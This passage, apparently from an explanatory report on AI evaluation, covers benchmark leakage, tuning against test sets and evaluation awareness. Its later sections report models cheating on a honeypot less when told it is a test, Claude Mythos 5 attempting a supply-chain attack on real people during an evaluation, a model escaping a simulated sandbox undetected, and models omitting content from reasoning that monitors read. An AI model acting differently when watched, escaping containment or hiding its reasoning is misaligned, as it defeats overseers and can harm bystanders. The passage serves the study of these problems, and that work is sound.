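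To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training text included between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten test sets, most of which had around 1,000 items. They shuffled each set before inserting it, so they knew the items were exchangeable. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of pervasive leakage.

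That negative result doesn't rule out other kinds of leak, because the test detects only memorised order. It would miss a benchmark that someone shuffled before training, a few items quoted on a web forum, or a paraphrase of a question with its answer. It also requires access to the model's log probabilities. A positive result shows that the model has seen the file, but the p-value doesn't measure how many points the leak added, because a model could remember the order of the questions without having learned any answers.

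The test can also wrongly indicate a leak if the published order has a pattern. Questions sorted by subject, or several questions in a row about one passage, are more predictable in that order than when shuffled. A model would therefore assign the published order a higher probability even if it had never seen the file.

This complicates a later use of the test in *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models across many languages. *MEGAVERSE* applied the test to models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Gemma. One of the datasets it flagged, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, so grouping could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it, because grouping should have affected the base version of Gemma too. A tester can rule out this explanation by shuffling whole passages and keeping the questions about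 each passage together.

### Public, private and freshly written items

Comparing scores on published and unpublished items gives more direct evidence about the size of the problem. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance tasks, with 149 registered teams and 300 logged submission attempts. Teams had scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers also scored their systems on hidden scenarios. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues report in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) that mean scores in the planning track were 11.3 points lower on the hidden scenarios than on the public leaderboard.

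An evaluator who treated the public and hidden scenarios as one exchangeable list would have expected no systematic drop. But the drop doesn't show why the two sets differ. The teams may have fitted their systems to the public scenarios, or the hidden scenarios may have been harder for everyone.

Publishing a random half of the items would separate the two explanations. Suppose a benchmark's makers write 1,000 items, pick 500 at random to publish and keep the other 500 secret. The random selection makes the two halves exchangeable before publication, so if the gap between a model's scores on them is too large for chance, it must come from something that happened afterwards. At a success rate of about 80%, the gap has a standard error of 2.5 points, so chance could plausibly produce a gap of 3 points but not one of 11.

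Most benchmarks have no secret half, so evaluators have to write fresh items later, and these may differ in difficulty even if the writers imitate the originals carefully. A model trained before the benchmark existed can serve as a control. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the published items and 78% on fresh ones, while the old model scores 60% and 54%. The old model can't have memorised either set, so its 6-point drop suggests that the fresh items are harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, about 6 points of the new model's 12-point drop are due to exposure to the published items. But the same increase in difficulty often lowers strong and weak models' scores by different amounts.

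Rewriting old test items takes less work than writing new ones. Patel and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, paraphrasing a request, renaming the equipment in it, shifting its dates or adding irrelevant details, and then checking whether the system still succeeds. If the success rate fell after "Chiller 6" was renamed, it would be hard to attribute the fall to a more difficult task. Adding irrelevant details, however, can make a task harder even for a system that has never seen the original.

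Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more elaborate audit in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. In the control condition, one copy of a model passes a question on as fully as it can, and another copy answers it. In the other conditions, one or more copies each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add noise, and the last copy answers from their combined output. Song and colleagues argue that damaged questions shouldn't produce better scores than intact ones on a clean benchmark. They found that several models did score better on damaged questions, and they attribute this to fragments that reactivate memories of leaked material.

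The improvements are weak evidence of leakage. Several rewritings give the answering copy different readings of a question, which could help even if the question is new to it. Song and colleagues allow for this in their derivation but assume the effect is small. They also used only 100 questions and tried different numbers of rewriters, so some improvements could be due to chance. Running the same procedure on questions written after the models' training would show how much of the improvement remains without leakage.

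### Repeated tuning against one test set

A score can also be too high without a leak. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants of a system on the same 100 items, and each variant has a true success rate of 80%. If the variants' luck is independent, the best one will score about 87% on average. If the developer reports only that score, an evaluator with a uniform F will forecast about 86% for the next item, although the true rate is 80%.

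The winner's 100 scores are still exchangeable with one another, because the selection treated all the items alike. But they are not exchangeable with its scores on new items, which played no part in choosing the winner. In this example the response rule never changed, and the extra points come from selecting the system that happened to be lucky on these items. A developer who also adjusts the system for particular test items changes the response rule on those items, as leakage does.

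Luck of this kind raises the best score less on larger benchmarks. With 10,000 items, the best of the 20 variants would exceed 80% by less than one percentage point. Real variants also tend to succeed on the same items, which reduces the effect further.

Tuning often distorts scores more than rankings. If a rival with a true rate of 70% also reports the best of 20 variants, it will score about 78%, and the system with a true rate of 80% will usually stay ahead. Rankings can be wrong when competitors tune by different amounts. A rival with a true rate of 84% that submits only one variant will usually score below the tuned 80% system.

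The competition's planning track fits this pattern. Among its 20 ranked teams, the correlation between public and private rankings was 0.69, even though the average score fell by 11.3 points. The public scores took only eight different values, and the many resulting ties limited how well the public ranking could predict the private one.

In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, and *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* concludes that public standing does not predict hidden robustness. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of only 13 teams. Patel and colleagues give a 95% interval from about −0.64 to +0.45 and call the result suggestive only. The interval makes a very close match between the rankings unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. A buyer choosing between systems could therefore get some help from a public leaderboard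 like this one, but should not expect the winner to repeat its score.

### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

Secret, newly written items prevent leakage, but a model may still recognise them as test items, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

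That figure describes how often the possibility came up, and a model can mention it without changing what it does. Suppose a model treats a share b_test of prompts as tests during evaluation and a share b_use in actual use. On the same tasks, it succeeds with probability u when it treats a prompt as a test and v when it doesn't. The difference between the two scores is then

(b_test − b_use) × (u − v)

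With b_test = 0.96, b_use = 0.10, u = 0.9 and v = 0.7, the evaluation overstates success in use by about 17 percentage points. If u = v, the difference is zero however often the model suspects a test. UK AISI's figure is relevant only to b_test, and may be too high even for that, because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the possibility.

Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. The company's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges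 that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema fairly objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The 43% could include cases where the model behaved better because it suspected a test and cases where it behaved worse.

Comparing transcripts in which the model does and doesn't suspect a test wouldn't show whether suspicion changes its behaviour, because strange or extreme scenarios are more likely to cause both suspicion and bad behaviour. A better experiment changes what the model is told and keeps the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a *honeypot*, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. The only change was an extra opening line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

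| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with added safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The fall from 34% to 7% is good evidence that the response rule can depend on signs of a test. But it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from working it out.

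The broadest evidence comes from OpenAI and points in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models and found that all of them had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. In the evaluations, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

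Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed success rates substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective changed them in the other. In these experiments, what the agent was told about the objective mattered more than whether it was told it was being evaluated.

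This may partly explain why peralice found such a large effect. The added line revealed that there was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective. The effect also varied between models, and the same line barely affected Fable 5.1. An evaluator therefore can't assume that recognition always makes a model look safer than it is, or apply one standard correction to every model. The production comparison relies on judgement to match "comparable" situations, so some of the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found may come from differences in the tasks.

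A model can also mistake real use for a test. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. So b_use isn't zero, and conduct that appears only when a model believes it is being tested can still do harm in real use. The model's stated belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour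 as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Counting how often models say they suspect a test may become less informative as models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December article, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises some of the results. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures on how often this happens without an instruction. If it does happen, a fall in stated suspicions could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it writes about them less.

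In one result from that summary, researchers asked Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. The model refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. The better forecast for similar requests in use depends on why the model refused. If it would also refuse outside a test, the better forecast is 16%. If it refused only because it suspected a test, and would otherwise have escaped undetected at the same rate in those runs as in the rest, the better forecast is 45%.

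### Test prompts a model cannot tell from real ones

A model can't respond to a difference that its input doesn't contain. If test prompts have the same distribution as real ones, including the surrounding instructions, files and tools, the same model will have the same expected score on both. That would justify Premise 3, whether or not the model treats some prompts as tests.

Approximate similarity gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of test and real prompts, and the best possible detector identifies which is which with probability a. Then

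|test score − score in use| ≤ 2a − 1

because the success probability for each full input lies between 0 and 1, and 2a − 1 is the total variation distance between the two kinds of input. A detector that is right 50% of the time is only guessing, so the scores must agree. At 55%, they can differ by at most 10 points, and at 80% by as much as 60. For the 20-point gap in the opening example to occur, the best detector must be right at least 60% of the time. The bound covers leakage too, since a detector could recognise published items.

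Indistinguishable prompts are sufficient but not necessary, because a model could recognise every test and still act as it would otherwise. cheema quotes Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which Anthropic asks for this consistency. The bound is hard to apply in practice because nobody has the best possible detector. If a classifier, or the tested model itself, fails to separate the prompts, another detector might still succeed.

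UK AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic by simulating a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with its software than with Petri, the Anthropic framework it was based on. The researchers also ran the software on summaries of real tasks from the institute's own use of a coding agent. If a model can still identify those runs as tests, the clues are more likely to come from the software than from the choice of task. Although the models considered the possibility of a test less often, they could still distinguish evaluation from deployment.

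*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI uses real conversations instead. OpenAI takes recent conversations with the users' identities removed, keeps the opening of each one fixed and tests how a new model continues it. It has also applied the method to agents that use tools. Because the openings come from users, the method addresses both the mix of tasks and the risk that a model recognises the prompts as tests. It still misses whatever the logs don't record, and any simulated tool or user reply after the opening may reveal that the conversation is a test.

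Models may recognise hand-written prompts as tests, and outside researchers seldom have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine collections of public chats as an alternative to hand-written prompts in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Public chats are closer to what people ask in practice, but developers can also train on them. A realistic collection that today's models have not seen may therefore be a leaked test set for later models, unless its owners keep part of it private.
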